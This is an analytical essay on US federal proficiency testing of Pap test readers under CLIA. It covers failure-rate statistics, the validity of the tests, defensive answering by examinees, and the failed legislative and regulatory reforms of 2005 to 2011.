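Laboratories stain their slides slightly differently, and readers get used to their own laboratory's colors. Testing programs partly allow for this. CAP's program, for example, gives ThinPrep slides to people who normally read them, but the staining can still look unfamiliar. Birdsong (2006), in *Comments on Gynecologic Cytology Proficiency Testing*, told CLIAC that examinees had complained of variable staining and of cells that were hard to classify. Some also reported finding a few abnormal cells on slides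 that the program graded as normal. If they were right, the most thorough readers were the most likely to lose points. The extra time on the test would make this worse by giving readers longer to find stray cells.

The proficiency test's answer form is stricter than an ordinary report. At work, a pathologist can add qualifying comments or report atypical cells of undetermined significance, and a test for human papillomavirus can then help decide what the patient needs. On the proficiency test, the pathologist has to choose one of four answers, which makes borderline slides harder than they would be at work.

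Examinees may not discuss slides with each other or look anything up. At work, a reader who is unsure can usually show the slide to a colleague, and this appears to help. In CAP's educational program between 2000 and 2005, Crothers and colleagues found that pathologists called 1.2% of negative slides HSIL or cancer, and cytotechnologists called 0.9%. When a laboratory submitted a joint answer, the rate was 0.7%. The comparison covers only false alarms, so it doesn't show whether consultation also prevents missed lesions.

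The ban on consultation makes the test unfair to a reader who knows her limits. A reader who is confident and wrong loses the same number of points as one who gives the same wrong answer but has doubts and would have asked for a second opinion at work, although the second reader is much safer. But the test does measure the skill of reading a slide alone, which someone has to do before anyone can decide whether the slide needs a second opinion.

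Missing history has a similar effect. CAP evidently gives examinees some information about each case, because Lane mentions that appeal referees receive the same information. But an examinee can't call the patient's doctor or pull her earlier slides. Knowing that a woman is past menopause, for instance, can help explain thin, immature-looking cells that resemble a high-grade lesion. Without such details, the test is probably harder than ordinary work. Occasionally it may be easier, because at work a reader who knows a patient's last five results were normal may take less care over the sixth.

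By 2006 a growing number of laboratories also used computerized machines that directed readers to the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, and nobody in those laboratories still screened conventional smears in the traditional way. Birdsong and colleagues argued that a test without these machines could not meet the statute's requirement of normal working conditions.

However, Birdsong told the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee that, according to the manufacturers, the machines were not ready for proficiency testing. Test slides have to travel from laboratory to laboratory, but the machines could not process the same slide repeatedly or on several instruments. Differences in staining and preparation also caused problems.

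The test therefore required people who normally worked with a machine to search a whole slide, a skill they might rarely use. A good reader could fail because she was out of practice, and a reader who passed could still rely too much on the machine at work and overlook cells outside the areas it selected.

These disadvantages and the benefits of extra time and frequent lesions affect readers differently. The test conditions may greatly help a hurried reader who is good at spotting obvious lesions, but may hurt a careful one who depends on colleagues.

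### How people answer when their jobs depend on it

Every slide in CAP's graded test had first circulated in its educational program, where a wrong answer did not threaten anyone's right to work, so comparing answers to the same slides in the two programs can show whether the test changes how people read. Hughes and colleagues (2009) made this comparison using the first CAP test in 2006. On the test, both pathologists and cytotechnologists were more likely to call a negative slide abnormal and less likely to call an abnormal slide negative. Lane, who summarized the study, attributed this to the scoring, which makes it safer to call a borderline slide abnormal.

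Herpes slides are a particularly clear example. Herpes counts as negative on the test, but infected cells can look like HSIL at an early stage. CAP Today's *PT performance of HSV, Candida challenges* describes a study by Moriarty and colleagues in which examinees got 96.6% of herpes slides right, compared with 98.6% on graded slides before the test began. The error rate had risen from 1.4% to 3.4%. Readers' results on educational slides did not change over the same period, so defensive answering explains the rise much better than a loss of skill.

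The rate of missed lesions also suggests that examinees were more cautious during the test, although less clearly. In 2006 and 2007, they called 1% of HSIL and cancer slides negative, whereas results from the educational program had suggested rates of 1.2% for conventional slides and 2.2% for liquid-based ones. Caution was probably only one of the causes, because CAP had withdrawn some poor slides by 2007 and some people who failed in 2006 had left.

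At first sight, examinees were no more likely to call a negative slide HSIL or cancer on the test than before the test began. The overall rate was 1.0% before and 0.9% on the test. It fell from 1.2% to 0.8% for pathologists and hardly changed for cytotechnologists. Crothers and colleagues had expected this rate to rise too, because calling a slide HSIL or cancer best protects an examinee from automatic failure.

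But the test had an easier mix of negative slides, which hides an increase within some types. The rate rose from 1.0% to 1.4% for ordinary negative slides and from 0.6% to 0.9% for herpes slides. The fall among pathologists may have another cause. Most of them could see a cytotechnologist's answers on the test, whereas many had probably read the slides alone in the educational program. Crothers and colleagues suspect that some pathologists accepted the cytotechnologist's answer even when they first disagreed.

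Taken together, the studies make it fairly likely that people read more defensively when their jobs are at stake, though the changes are small in absolute terms. The direction of the change matters more than its size, because the test is meant to find people who miss lesions, and examinees miss fewer when they read defensively. Their scores therefore tend to understate how often they miss lesions in ordinary work, which is the error most dangerous to patients.

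The studies probably don't capture the whole difference between the test and ordinary work. People in the educational program also knew that someone had chosen the slides and already had the answers. Comparing the program with the test therefore shows the effect of higher stakes, but not the effect of reading patients' slides all day when few have lesions.

### Testing the person or the laboratory

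The professional societies' broadest objection to individual testing was that cytology is teamwork. Birdsong and colleagues wrote that most practitioners do not make decisions alone, and that a realistic test has to let them consult. They wanted to test laboratories instead, as in every other field CLIA covers. Testing a laboratory would also show whether its quality checks work, and those checks should identify any weak reader.

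They believed that the existing statute allowed this because it calls for "periodic confirmation and evaluation" of individuals' proficiency and, in their view, does not specify how to do it. But the sentence they quoted goes on to require "announced and unannounced on-site proficiency testing of such individuals". In September 2005, 103 members of the House of Representatives made a similar mistake in a letter suggesting that CMS had invented individual testing in its 1992 rule. CMS correctly replied that testing laboratories instead of individuals would contradict the plain language of the law.

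That doesn't show that Congress made a good choice. CMS's practical argument, based on Maryland's results, was that laboratory scores would hide weak readers. If nine readers in a laboratory get 95% of slides right and a tenth gets 80%, their average is 93.5%, which is above the pass mark. If they consult each other and submit a joint answer, the weak reader may have no effect on the score.

Pathologists who screen without a cytotechnologist fail the proficiency test more often than other readers. CAP Today's *Pap proficiency testing for whom when and why* treats this as evidence of the team's value, while CMS saw it as a reason to test individuals. Both can be right, because a team may be better than its members and still include someone who shouldn't be reading slides alone.

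The test is still partly a team test for a pathologist who sees a cytotechnologist's marks and answers before giving her own. If the cytotechnologist leaves a group of abnormal cells unmarked, the pathologist may never look at them, and both may fail. A mediocre pathologist may also pass by agreeing with an excellent cytotechnologist.

A testing provider told the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee that there was 90% agreement between pathologists and their cytotechnologists, but that figure doesn't show that pathologists simply copy. Two readers who work independently and each get 95% of slides right would both be right on about 90% of them (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree about as often as the provider reported. It would be more useful to know what pathologists did on the slides their cytotechnologists got wrong. An independent pathologist with 95% accuracy would correct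 nearly all of those errors, while one who copied would repeat them.

The best argument for testing individuals is that cytotechnologists can consult colleagues only about abnormal cells they notice. The societies were right that individual tests underrate readers who consult well, but consultation does little for the patients Congress was most worried about, those whose abnormal cells go unnoticed.

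A laboratory can test both its individual staff and their teamwork. CLIAC's members thought it unfair that cytology was the only field with individual testing, but their chair reminded them that new regulations could not change the statute. The members recommended encouraging laboratories to join educational programs as well, and asking inspectors to check whether they had.

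## What the results show, and whether a pass predicts good work

The national test has produced two decades of results for nearly everyone in the United States who reads Pap tests. In 2005, 9% of them failed on the first attempt. By 2007 fewer than 4% did, and the rate has stayed low since. The failure rates below come from CMS's published counts for 2005 to 2020 and its *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* for 2025.

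**Share of readers who failed the first attempt**

| Year | People tested | All readers | Cytotechnologists | Pathologists reading after a cytotechnologist | Primary screening pathologists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2005 | 12,831 | 9.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 33.3% |
| 2006 | 12,572 | 5.4% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 17.3% |
| 2007 | 12,460 | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| 2010 | 12,070 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
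| 2015 | 10,740 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 10.2% |
| 2020 | 9,543 | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 2025 | 8,535 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 15.8% |

The counts are safer to use than the printed percentages, because CMS's tables contain two misprints that later editions repeat. The tables list 20,741 passes in 2017, but only 11,023 people took the test and 282 of them failed, so the correct number is 10,741. The tables also give a 90% pass rate in 2015 for pathologists who read after a cytotechnologist, but 5,367 of those 5,457 pathologists passed, which is 98%.

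In 2025, 290 people failed, compared with about 196 if the failure rate had stayed at its 2023 level. Chance very rarely produces a gap that large. The overall failure rate was the highest since 2007, and all three groups did worse than in 2023. CMS gives no explanation. Readers all over the country are unlikely to have lost skill at the same time, so harder or more worn slides seem a likelier cause, or perhaps a change in how one of the programs ran its test. A year's pass rate probably depends on the slides as well as the readers, so the much larger change between 2005 and 2007 may not reflect readers' skill alone.

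### The people who never passed

Most people who fail the first test pass the second. The counts for all four attempts come from *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* and *Final 2006 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*.

| Attempt | Took it, 2005 | Failed, 2005 | Took it, 2006 | Failed, 2006 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 12,831 | 1,177 (9%) | 12,572 | 678 (5%) |
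| Second | 1,128 | 110 (10%) | 615 | 36 (6%) |
| Third | 60 | 8 (13%) | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 2006, about 5% of the cytotechnologists who took the second test failed it, as did about 5% of the pathologists who read after a cytotechnologist. These rates were close to each group's failure rate on the first test, which again suggests that most first failures were bad luck.

Fewer people took each retest than had failed the test before it. Subtraction shows that 104 people ended the 2005 cycle without a pass, as did 76 in the 2006 cycle. In 173 of these 180 cases, the person stopped before taking a third test. The law doesn't require a reader to stop until a third failure, which only 11 people reached in the two years. CMS doesn't report why the others dropped out. Some may have retired or changed jobs for unrelated reasons, but many presumably decided that reading Pap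 tests was no longer worth the trouble.

Primary screening pathologists were fewer than 4% of the people tested in 2005, but they were 56 of the 104 who never passed. About 12% of the primary screening pathologists tested ended the year without a pass, compared with 0.3% of cytotechnologists. Of the 56, 24 failed once and did not return, and another 29 failed twice and did not take the third test. After a second failure, a colleague has to start re-examining the reader's slides. A large laboratory can arrange this, but a pathologist who works alone has no colleague to do it, which may explain why so many stopped at that point.

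Crothers and colleagues reported in CAP Today that six physicians and no cytotechnologists failed two or three retests in CAP's program from 2006 to 2013. They gave the rate as 0.016%, which implies a denominator of about 37,500. Pathologists would have taken about that many tests with CAP over those eight years, so the rate is probably per test, not per person. Crothers and colleagues concluded that most people who read Pap tests are proficient and that removing practitioners through the test has brought only slight gains.

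Six is a poor measure of how many people the test removed, because it leaves out everyone who gave up after one or two failures. The conclusion about proficiency has better support. Crothers and colleagues noted that more than 99% of participants pass within three attempts, and the national counts for 2005 and 2006 agree. Under the simple probability model, a reader who gets 80% of slides right has a 31% chance of failing three times in a row. If fewer than 1% of readers fail to pass within three attempts, no more than about three in a hundred can be that weak. But this limit applies only to the slides in the test, and readers could be much weaker on the harder slides that programs leave out.

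### Why primary screening pathologists fail more often

Ducatman, Bentz and colleagues (2011), in *Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures*, analyzed 37,029 first attempts at the national test from the first four years of CAP's program. Primary screening pathologists had the highest failure rate, 13.7%, compared with 4.2% for pathologists who read after a cytotechnologist and 3.4% for cytotechnologists. This doesn't mean that primary screening pathologists miss lesions at that rate.

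The groups failed for different reasons. Three quarters of the cytotechnologists who failed had called a high-grade lesion or cancer negative, which is the automatic failure. Among primary screening pathologists, 64% of the failures came from false alarms. (This makes it even less likely that the 11% rate of automatic failure that Howerton reported for Maryland's cytotechnologists was a share of their failures.)

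The scoring tables account for part of the gap, because a pathologist loses more points for a false alarm than a cytotechnologist does. Ducatman and colleagues found that more primary screening pathologists would have passed under the cytotechnologists' table. The stricter table has some logic, because no one else reads the slide before a primary screening pathologist reports it, so a false alarm goes straight to the patient. But a woman whose pathologist failed because of false alarms was more likely to face an unnecessary colposcopy than an undetected cancer.

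The scoring may not explain the whole gap, though. Of the 194 failures among primary screening pathologists, 70 were not attributed to false alarms. If all 70 were missed high-grade lesions, they would amount to 4.9% of the tests this group took. The corresponding figure for cytotechnologists is 2.5%. Primary screening pathologists could therefore miss serious lesions up to twice as often as cytotechnologists, even though most of their failures were due to false alarms.

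Crothers and colleagues thought the results suggested that the test had discouraged primary screening pathologists from practicing. The number who took it fell by 61%, from 468 in 2005 to 183 in 2025, compared with falls of 40% among cytotechnologists and 24% among other pathologists. HPV tests have been replacing some Pap tests and are still spreading. *Global Performance* reports that the number of laboratories in an international quality check on HPV screening rose from 84 in 2022 to 132 in 2024.

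The number of primary screening pathologists fell by only 17% in the first five years after 2005, when a third of them had just failed, and by a further 53% from 2010 to 2025. If the test had driven them out, one would expect the sharpest fall to come first. They left faster than the other groups in both periods, though, so the test probably played some part. Some may also have hired a cytotechnologist and moved into the other category of pathologists, which would be good for patients even if the pathologist's own skill never changed.

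### Why fewer people fail now

From 2005 to 2007 the overall failure rate fell by about five and a half percentage points. When CMS (2009) proposed revising the test, it took this as a sign that testing had improved proficiency. But some other changes in those two years would have lowered the failure rate even if nobody had become a better reader.

The departure of weak readers can explain only a little of the fall in the failure rate. If all 104 people who never passed in 2005 had stopped reading Pap tests, the first-test failure rate would have dropped by less than one point, to 8.4% among the 12,727 who remained. The rate actually fell by almost four points the next year. Departures could explain more of the fall among primary screening pathologists, lowering their rate from 33% to about 24%, but the actual rate in 2006 was 17%. This calculation misses any readers who passed a retest and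 then left.

Better slides probably had a larger effect, since the first national program removed slides that too many examinees got wrong. The earlier comparison of validated and unvalidated high-grade slides suggests that, with one high-grade slide per test, validation would prevent about four automatic failures per hundred readers on conventional smears and about two on liquid-based slides. That would account for between about a third and three quarters of the fall.

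CAP brought its field-validated slides into the national test in 2006, but they probably don't explain that year's improvement in results. Of the 9,643 people who took CAP's test that year, 589 failed, or about 6%. Subtracting CAP's numbers from the national totals leaves about 2,900 people in the other two programs, who failed at a lower rate, between 3% and 4.5% depending on how CMS counted successful appeals. Laboratories chose their own program, so the groups may have differed in skill. But a simple explanation for the lower rate outside CAP's program is that many people there were taking a familiar test for the second time, with slides that had already been used for a year.

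Practice with the format is a plausible cause of the rise in pass rates. CMS pointed out in its 2009 proposal that pass rates had also risen over time in the New York and Maryland programs. Experienced examinees know how to pace themselves over two hours and what the answer form looks like, and they have had time to study the scoring tables. We can't tell from the state programs how much practice mattered, because those programs could also have dropped bad slides and lost weak readers over the years.

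Readers may also have become better at their work. People who fear losing their jobs have good reason to study, and some of that study should help patients. Formal retraining can't have contributed much, because the rules require it only after a second failure, and only 110 people failed a second time in 2005. If skill had risen generally, we would also expect better results on slides that don't count toward the test. Results on herpes slides in CAP's educational program did not change, but recognizing herpes is only a small part of the work.

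CMS did not have the data to separate these causes. In 2009 it asked the testing programs how many people had failed automatically, how many of those had also made other errors, and which false alarms and missed lesions had led to the other failures. These figures would have helped, particularly if the programs had also reported how the same readers did from year to year on the same slides. On the evidence available, better slides and familiarity with the test seem the most likely causes of most of the fall, and nobody has shown how much readers really improved.

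### The study that compared scores with work

Ten years before national testing began, the CDC paid for a study of whether good test scores predict good work. In January 1995 it gave a two-year contract to a company called Analytical Sciences, which, for each participant, rescreened 500 slides that person had already reported in ordinary work. The company also gave each participant a glass-slide proficiency test, and the CDC gave them a second test on its computer prototype, which displayed images of slides.

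CMS describes 85 participants, of whom 73 were cytotechnologists and 12 were primary screening pathologists. The published analysis, *Do proficiency test results correlate with the work performance of screeners* (Keenlyside, Collins and colleagues, 1999), covers 81 people and slides from 40,245 women. Keenlyside and colleagues sorted every diagnosis into the four answers that the federal test uses, then adjusted the work scores for differences in the mix of lesions before comparing them with the test scores.

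The rank correlation was 0.24 for both tests under the cytotechnologists' scoring table. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put people in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Keenlyside and colleagues reasonably concluded that a ten-slide test "gives some indication of the true performance of screeners".

CMS described the correlation of 0.24 as a "moderate correlation" and explained in brackets that this meant it was unlikely to be a chance finding. But how strong a correlation is and how likely it is to be a chance finding are separate questions. With 81 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero only about 3% of the time, so there probably was a real connection. Most researchers would call 0.24 weak, though, and with so few participants the true value could plausibly be anywhere from just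 above zero to about 0.44.

With a correlation of 0.24, a test score is a weak guide to how well one reader works. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two readers on the test would also be the better reader at work about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A test that failed the lowest-scoring fifth would catch about 31% of the weakest fifth of readers at work and miss the other 69%. Failing a fifth of readers at random would catch 20%.

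The low figure is partly the fault of such a short test. Random errors in either score hide some of the connection between them, so skill on test slides may be more closely related to skill at work than 0.24 suggests. Psychologists measure reliability on a scale from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a test that always ranks people in the same order. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ten-slide test has a reliability of 0.3. A 60-slide test with similar slides would then have a reliability of 0.72, and its expected correlation with the work scores would be:

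0.24 × √(0.72/0.3) ≈ 0.37

Even a perfectly reliable test would reach only about 0.44. A longer test would predict the quality of someone's work better, but its result would still be far too uncertain to show whether a particular person reads slides well.

CMS listed four limits of the study:

- it compared a test of ten slides with a rescreen of 500;
- for a few participants, the 500 slides did not include all four categories;
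- nobody had field-validated the glass slides or the computer images;
- three pathologists had not agreed on the answers for the rescreened slides.

Most of these limits would add noise and make the test look worse than it was. The second limit is serious because high-grade lesions are so rare that 500 slides would typically contain fewer than four. The study could measure how well a person read ordinary slides, but it could barely measure how often that person missed a serious lesion, the error Congress cared about most.

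Other limits probably made the test look better, or leave its value uncertain. Every participant screened whole slides, so the study provides no evidence about pathologists who read after a cytotechnologist. Nobody's right to work depended on the scores, so participants had much less reason to answer defensively. The slides also differed from the validated ones CAP uses now, and the correlation for those could be higher or lower.

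The miss rates found by the rescreening are more worrying than the correlation. In their ordinary work, participants had apparently called 16% of the low-grade lesions and 15% of the high-grade ones normal, while people who took CAP's test in 2006 and 2007 called only 1% of high-grade and cancer slides negative. The rescreeners may have overcalled some slides, and readers may have improved in the decade between, but a fifteenfold difference is hard to explain by these alone. The test's clearer slides and easier conditions probably account for much of it, so a reader can pass easily and still miss lesions that matter.

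The study therefore supports checking a sample of someone's ordinary slides after a low score. It gives very weak support for stopping someone from working because of the score alone, and little assurance to patients about a reader who has passed.

### The missing follow-up

Nobody appears to have repeated the study since every reader in the country began taking the test, although the national scores would make a much larger one possible. The obvious obstacle is the work of rescreening hundreds of mostly normal slides for each reader.

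Laboratories have cheaper ways to estimate what a reader misses. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes one that a laboratory at McGill University in Montreal used for 16 months from November 2006. Colleagues looked at each of 51,792 routine smears for 45 to 90 seconds before the full screening. The laboratory used the results to estimate the share of abnormal slides that each cytotechnologist caught. An American laboratory that did the same could compare its estimates with its staff's proficiency scores.

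American laboratories already have another source of information. When a patient has a new high-grade result, CLIA requires the laboratory to review her negative slides from the previous five years. Those reviews turn up missed lesions, and the laboratory knows who read each slide. One laboratory would find too few missed lesions for a useful comparison with test scores, but several hundred laboratories together might find enough. CMS keeps the scores confidential and would have to link them to the review results, but it could do this without publishing anyone's name.

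Breast screening shows that test scores can be linked to records of real work. England records its breast screening readers' work in a national system, and the readers also take an annual self-assessment on difficult cases. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018) matched the two sets of records for 533 readers in *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance*. They noted that an earlier regional study had found a strong correlation for cancer detection.

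Another breast screening study, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 readers around the year they first took a test on a standard set of mammograms. Readers who found more of the cancers in the test set also had larger increases in their detection of real cancers, with a correlation of 0.69. That is much higher than 0.24, but it measures a link with how much readers' work changed, not with how good it was. Readers who raised more false alarms on the test also tended to improve more in detection, so some of the improvement may have come from calling more women back. Reading a mammogram is also a different task from searching a slide for a few small cells. These studies are a reason to expect that test scores can predict work to some extent, but they don't show how well the Pap test examination does so.

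### Whether patients are better off

The law was meant to prevent cancers, so in 2014 Crothers and colleagues looked for its effect in cancer statistics. In the United States, new cases of invasive cervical cancer fell from 14.79 per 100,000 women in 1975 to 6.93 in 2006, an average drop of about 2.5% a year. After national testing began, the rate kept falling but more slowly, reaching 6.73 in 2011, a drop of about 0.6% a year.

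This is not evidence against the test. A falling rate often levels off after the easiest gains, and Crothers and colleagues pointed out that better Pap technology, HPV tests and new screening rules also affected the figures. The period was also too short, because many cancers that better reading in 2005 might have prevented would not have appeared by 2011.

Even a useful test would barely change the national incidence of cervical cancer. If misreading accounts for 5% to 10% of cases, as a CLIAC member estimated in 2006, and the test prevents a tenth of those errors, incidence would fall by 0.5% to 1%, or at most 0.07 cases per 100,000 women. That drop would be too small to distinguish from the other changes in incidence. A more informative study would have compared Maryland, which tested its readers from 1995, with similar states that did not test theirs until 2005, and would have counted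 missed lesions instead of cancers.

The professions reviewed the evidence in June 2011 at a national CAP conference on quality in gynecologic cytology. Crothers explains in CAP Today that the conference followed a 2010 agreement with the CDC to study laboratory practices through surveys, a literature review and several working groups. CLIA requires laboratories to collect a great deal of quality data, but according to *College of American Pathologists Gynecologic Cytopathology Quality Consensus Conference* (2013), the field did not agree on how to collect, compare or use the data.

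*The role of proficiency testing in ensuring quality* (Howell, Nayar and colleagues, 2013) reports the findings of the conference's working group on proficiency testing. Crothers and colleagues drew on these findings for their figure of 99% passing within three attempts. The conference also found that most laboratories take no remedial steps when somebody fails the first test. The rules don't require any, and it may be sensible not to retrain a reader who was probably just unlucky. But the most common kind of failure usually leads only to another test, which can hardly improve anyone's reading.

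Three years after the conference, Crothers and colleagues wrote that there was no solid, peer-reviewed evidence that the test improves patient care. Crothers chaired CAP's cytopathology committee, and her two co-authors worked for CAP. CAP had interests on both sides, because it opposed the federal requirement but also ran the test. A lack of evidence doesn't show that the test has no effect. Deterrence, for instance, would be very hard to detect. A pathologist who had always read a few Pap tests a week without much training might have stopped in 2004 because the test was coming, and would not appear in any table of results.

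CMS interpreted the same results differently. Its 2009 announcement said the first three years had demonstrated the program's importance. Its main example was the drop in the failure rate among primary screening pathologists from 33% to 11%, though it added that the remaining failures were "still of great concern". If a falling failure rate shows that the test works and the remaining failures show that it is still necessary, it is hard to see what results would have counted against the test.

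CMS was right, however, that the first round revealed something important. A third of the pathologists who screened slides alone failed on the first attempt, and no one had comparable national information about them at the time. Unfamiliar slides and strict scoring explain some of those failures, but the other groups faced the same slides, and the pathologists who read after a cytotechnologist were scored the same way. The results were a good reason to look closely at the work of pathologists who screened alone, whether or not the test itself improved it.

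CMS's second argument for continued testing in the proposed rule was that its inspectors, who recheck a sample of a laboratory's old slides, were still finding serious problems, including significant misdiagnoses. By then nearly everyone who read Pap tests had passed the proficiency test, so at least the recent errors must have come mostly from people who had passed. The errors show that patients still needed protection from bad reading, but the test had not screened out those readers, and inspectors found the errors by rechecking ordinary slides.

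## Attempts to reform or replace the test

By 2006 hardly anyone defended the 1992 rules as they stood, but the critics disagreed about what to do. Some wanted to make the test longer, less frequent and fairer, which CMS could do by changing its regulations. Others wanted to replace it with continuing education, in which everyone would still read practice slides each year but nobody would have to stop work because of a bad score. CMS held that this would need a new law. Supporters of replacement opposed the changes to the test and never got their law, so the ten-slide test stayed in use.

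### A bill to pause the test

In June 2005, six months into national testing, a coalition of state and national pathology societies asked the department to reconsider whether the test was relevant, valid and effective. If testing had to continue, they wanted it to be educational. They also called on Congress to intervene.

The House of Representatives responded by passing the Proficiency Testing Improvement Act of 2005 on 17 December 2005, one day after its introduction. The bill would have suspended the test for a year and stopped CMS from resuming it until the department had revised the rules. The new rules would have had to reflect how laboratory staff make decisions together, bring the scoring into line with current guidelines on patient care, and test people no more than once every two years. The bill would have kept the test and used the suspension to force the department to reform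 it.

The Senate never voted on the bill. Moriarty, Fatheree and Laucirica (2009) explained in *Cytology PT*, a CAP Today article on the campaign, that the legislative session ended before the Senate could consider it. That can't be the whole reason, because the bill reached a Senate committee in January 2006 and that Congress lasted until December. In June, Judith Yost of CMS told the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC) that the senators intended to hold the bill until they had CLIAC's advice.

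### The repairs CLIAC recommended

CLIAC agreed on 16 recommendations at that same meeting. Its workgroup of six pathologists and six cytotechnologists had prepared the options. The table compares the main recommendations with the proposal CMS published in 2009 and with the rules in force since CMS withdrew that proposal.

| | Rules before 2011 | CLIAC, 2006 | CMS proposal, 2009 | Since 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
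| Slides on the first test | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Interval | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Minimum number of HSIL or cancer slides | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One HSIL slide called negative, all others right | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Scoring tables | Separate | Single (Model X) | Separate | Separate |
| Biopsy for LSIL slides | Required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Field validation | Not required | Required | Required | Required through guidance |
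| Format | Glass | Glass, images or other approved media | Glass, images or other approved media | Glass |

The longer interval would help offset the extra work of the longer test. Programs would have to assemble bigger test sets, but they would test each reader less often and could spread routine testing over three years. New staff could still take a test when they arrived.

CLIAC also wanted examinees to learn from their mistakes. Programs only had to tell them the area in which they had failed, and members asked for more detailed feedback. One program said it could provide this safely because a computer drew each set from a large stock of slides. Another worried that readers could pass on the answers, because it didn't always change every slide before sending a set to the next laboratory. Members suggested giving the examinee's answer and the correct one without identifying the slide.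 This would protect the test, but examinees would learn little because they couldn't see which cells they had missed.

Most of the other recommendations dealt with fairness. Programs would have to explain in writing how they handle field validation and appeals. Anyone who took a test in a new format, such as digital images, could ask for a retest on glass slides while the format was being introduced. The rules would also replace "fail" with "score below 90", since nobody has finally failed until the retests are over.

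Yost told the committee that CMS and the CDC would move quickly once they had its recommendations. The draft rule reached the White House budget office, which reviews new regulations, 29 months later, in November 2008.

### Education instead of an examination

Meanwhile, the aim of the bills in Congress changed from repairing the test to abolishing it. The Cytology Proficiency Improvement Act, introduced in September 2006, would have ordered the department to end individual proficiency testing. Each laboratory would instead have had to ensure that everyone who read Pap tests took part in an approved education program every year, and to record the results. The program would have sent these readers slides chosen to improve how they found, recognized and interpreted abnormal cells. A matching Senate bill followed in November, but neither bill advanced before that Congress ended.

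Supporters tried again with a House bill in February 2007. The Senate version, introduced that December, added requirements on how laboratories would use each person's results, and the House adopted the same text before passing the bill on 8 April 2008. Moriarty and colleagues counted 175 cosponsors in the House and 42 in the Senate, from both parties. The Senate again did not vote before the Congress ended, and they blamed its crowded calendar. That may be right, but a bill to abolish a safeguard against missed cancers was probably also hard to pass quickly.

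The best argument for replacing the graded test with an education program is that the program can use the difficult slides that field validation removes from the test. Readers can learn from these slides when their jobs don't depend on the answers. They would also have less reason to answer defensively, so their results might show more accurately what they miss.

CAP's proposal is weak in how it deals with someone who keeps getting the slides wrong. In its 2009 comments to CMS, which CAP Today summarized, CAP wanted laboratory directors and the organizations that accredit laboratories to monitor the results. A conscientious director may judge a colleague better than a ten-slide test can, since the director sees that person's work all year. But Congress had acted in 1988 partly because laboratories had not dealt with their own weak readers. Monitoring by the director would also be least effective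 for a pathologist who screens slides alone and runs the laboratory, which is the case where monitoring matters most.

CAP, too, had a stake in this question. It already ran an education program of this kind and required the laboratories it accredited to take part, so the bill would have imposed something close to CAP's existing product on every laboratory. The proposal could still have been sound, but CAP's stake is a reason to ask for evidence that education would have found or improved weak readers better than the test did, and Congress never got such a comparison.

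### The 2009 proposal

CMS published its proposed rule on 16 January 2009. It accepted most of CLIAC's advice but proposed testing every two years instead of the three CLIAC had recommended, to balance the burden of testing against the risk that a weak reader would go undetected. Readers would have spent the same total time on the test as before, four hours every two years instead of two hours every year.

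CMS kept separate scoring tables for cytotechnologists and pathologists. Cytotechnologists would have been scored with the table from CLIAC's Model X, while pathologists would have lost 2.5 points out of 100 each time they confused LSIL with HSIL. The American Society for Cytotechnology had suggested a passing score of 80, but CMS kept it at 90 because few people were failing and even fewer failed the retest.

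The most important proposed change was to end automatic failure for missing one high-grade lesion. According to CMS's fact sheet *Proposals to Improve Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009), missing two would have meant failing. Each test would have contained at least two HSIL or cancer slides, which CMS expected to keep the difficulty about the same.

This was true of the share of high-grade slides, but not of the test's ability to detect a reader who misses them. With one high-grade slide on each annual test, a reader who misses one high-grade lesion in five and makes no other mistakes has a 20% chance of failing each year and a 36% chance of failing at least one first test in two years. On the proposed test, with two high-grade slides, the same reader would fail only by missing both, which has a 4% chance. A reader who missed one and lost points on any other slide would still have failed.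 CMS evidently saw this problem, because it asked the public how soon people should be retested if they could pass after missing a high-grade lesion.

Even so, the proposed test would probably have been better overall, because on the simple model it would catch about as many weak readers as the current rules do and fail far fewer competent ones. CMS could have dealt with the remaining weakness by putting more high-grade slides in each set.

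CMS also proposed several smaller changes. The people who supervised the test inside each laboratory, often colleagues of the examinees, would have had to pass an examination on testing procedures. If a laboratory gave the test improperly, everyone tested there would have scored zero. The pathologists who set the reference interpretations would have had to read Pap tests routinely themselves, which the 1992 rule had not required.

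### How the repairs failed

CAP opposed the proposal before it was made public. Moriarty and colleagues describe a delegation of pathologists and CAP staff that asked the budget office for a thorough analysis of costs and benefits. The delegation also asked whether the test had reduced missed lesions or improved patients' health, and it urged the office to have CMS withdraw the changes and support the education bill instead.

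After the proposed rule was published, CAP sent its members an alert on 6 March, eleven days before comments closed. Kaplan (2009) reposted it in *Appeal to withdraw proposed cytology PT regulation from CAP*. CAP said the rule made changes only "at the margins" and left a punitive test in place. It supplied a sample letter asking for the rule's withdrawal and told members to email its staff after commenting so that its lobbyists could follow up.

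CMS received 690 submissions containing 6,503 separate comments. According to *Cytology Proficiency Testing*, CMS's page on the rule's status, most of the comments asked for continuing education in place of the test. Because the comments followed such a campaign, they don't show what most readers wanted. Even if every submission came from a different reader, they would represent fewer than 6% of the roughly 12,500 people who took the test.

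CMS withdrew the rule on 8 April 2011, saying it would keep the existing requirements because the comments asked for something the statute didn't allow. But CMS could have rejected those comments and still made the proposed changes, which were within its powers and which its own advisers had recommended. More likely, CMS withdrew the rule because almost nobody still supported the changes, and it would have had to defend them against the profession they were meant to help.

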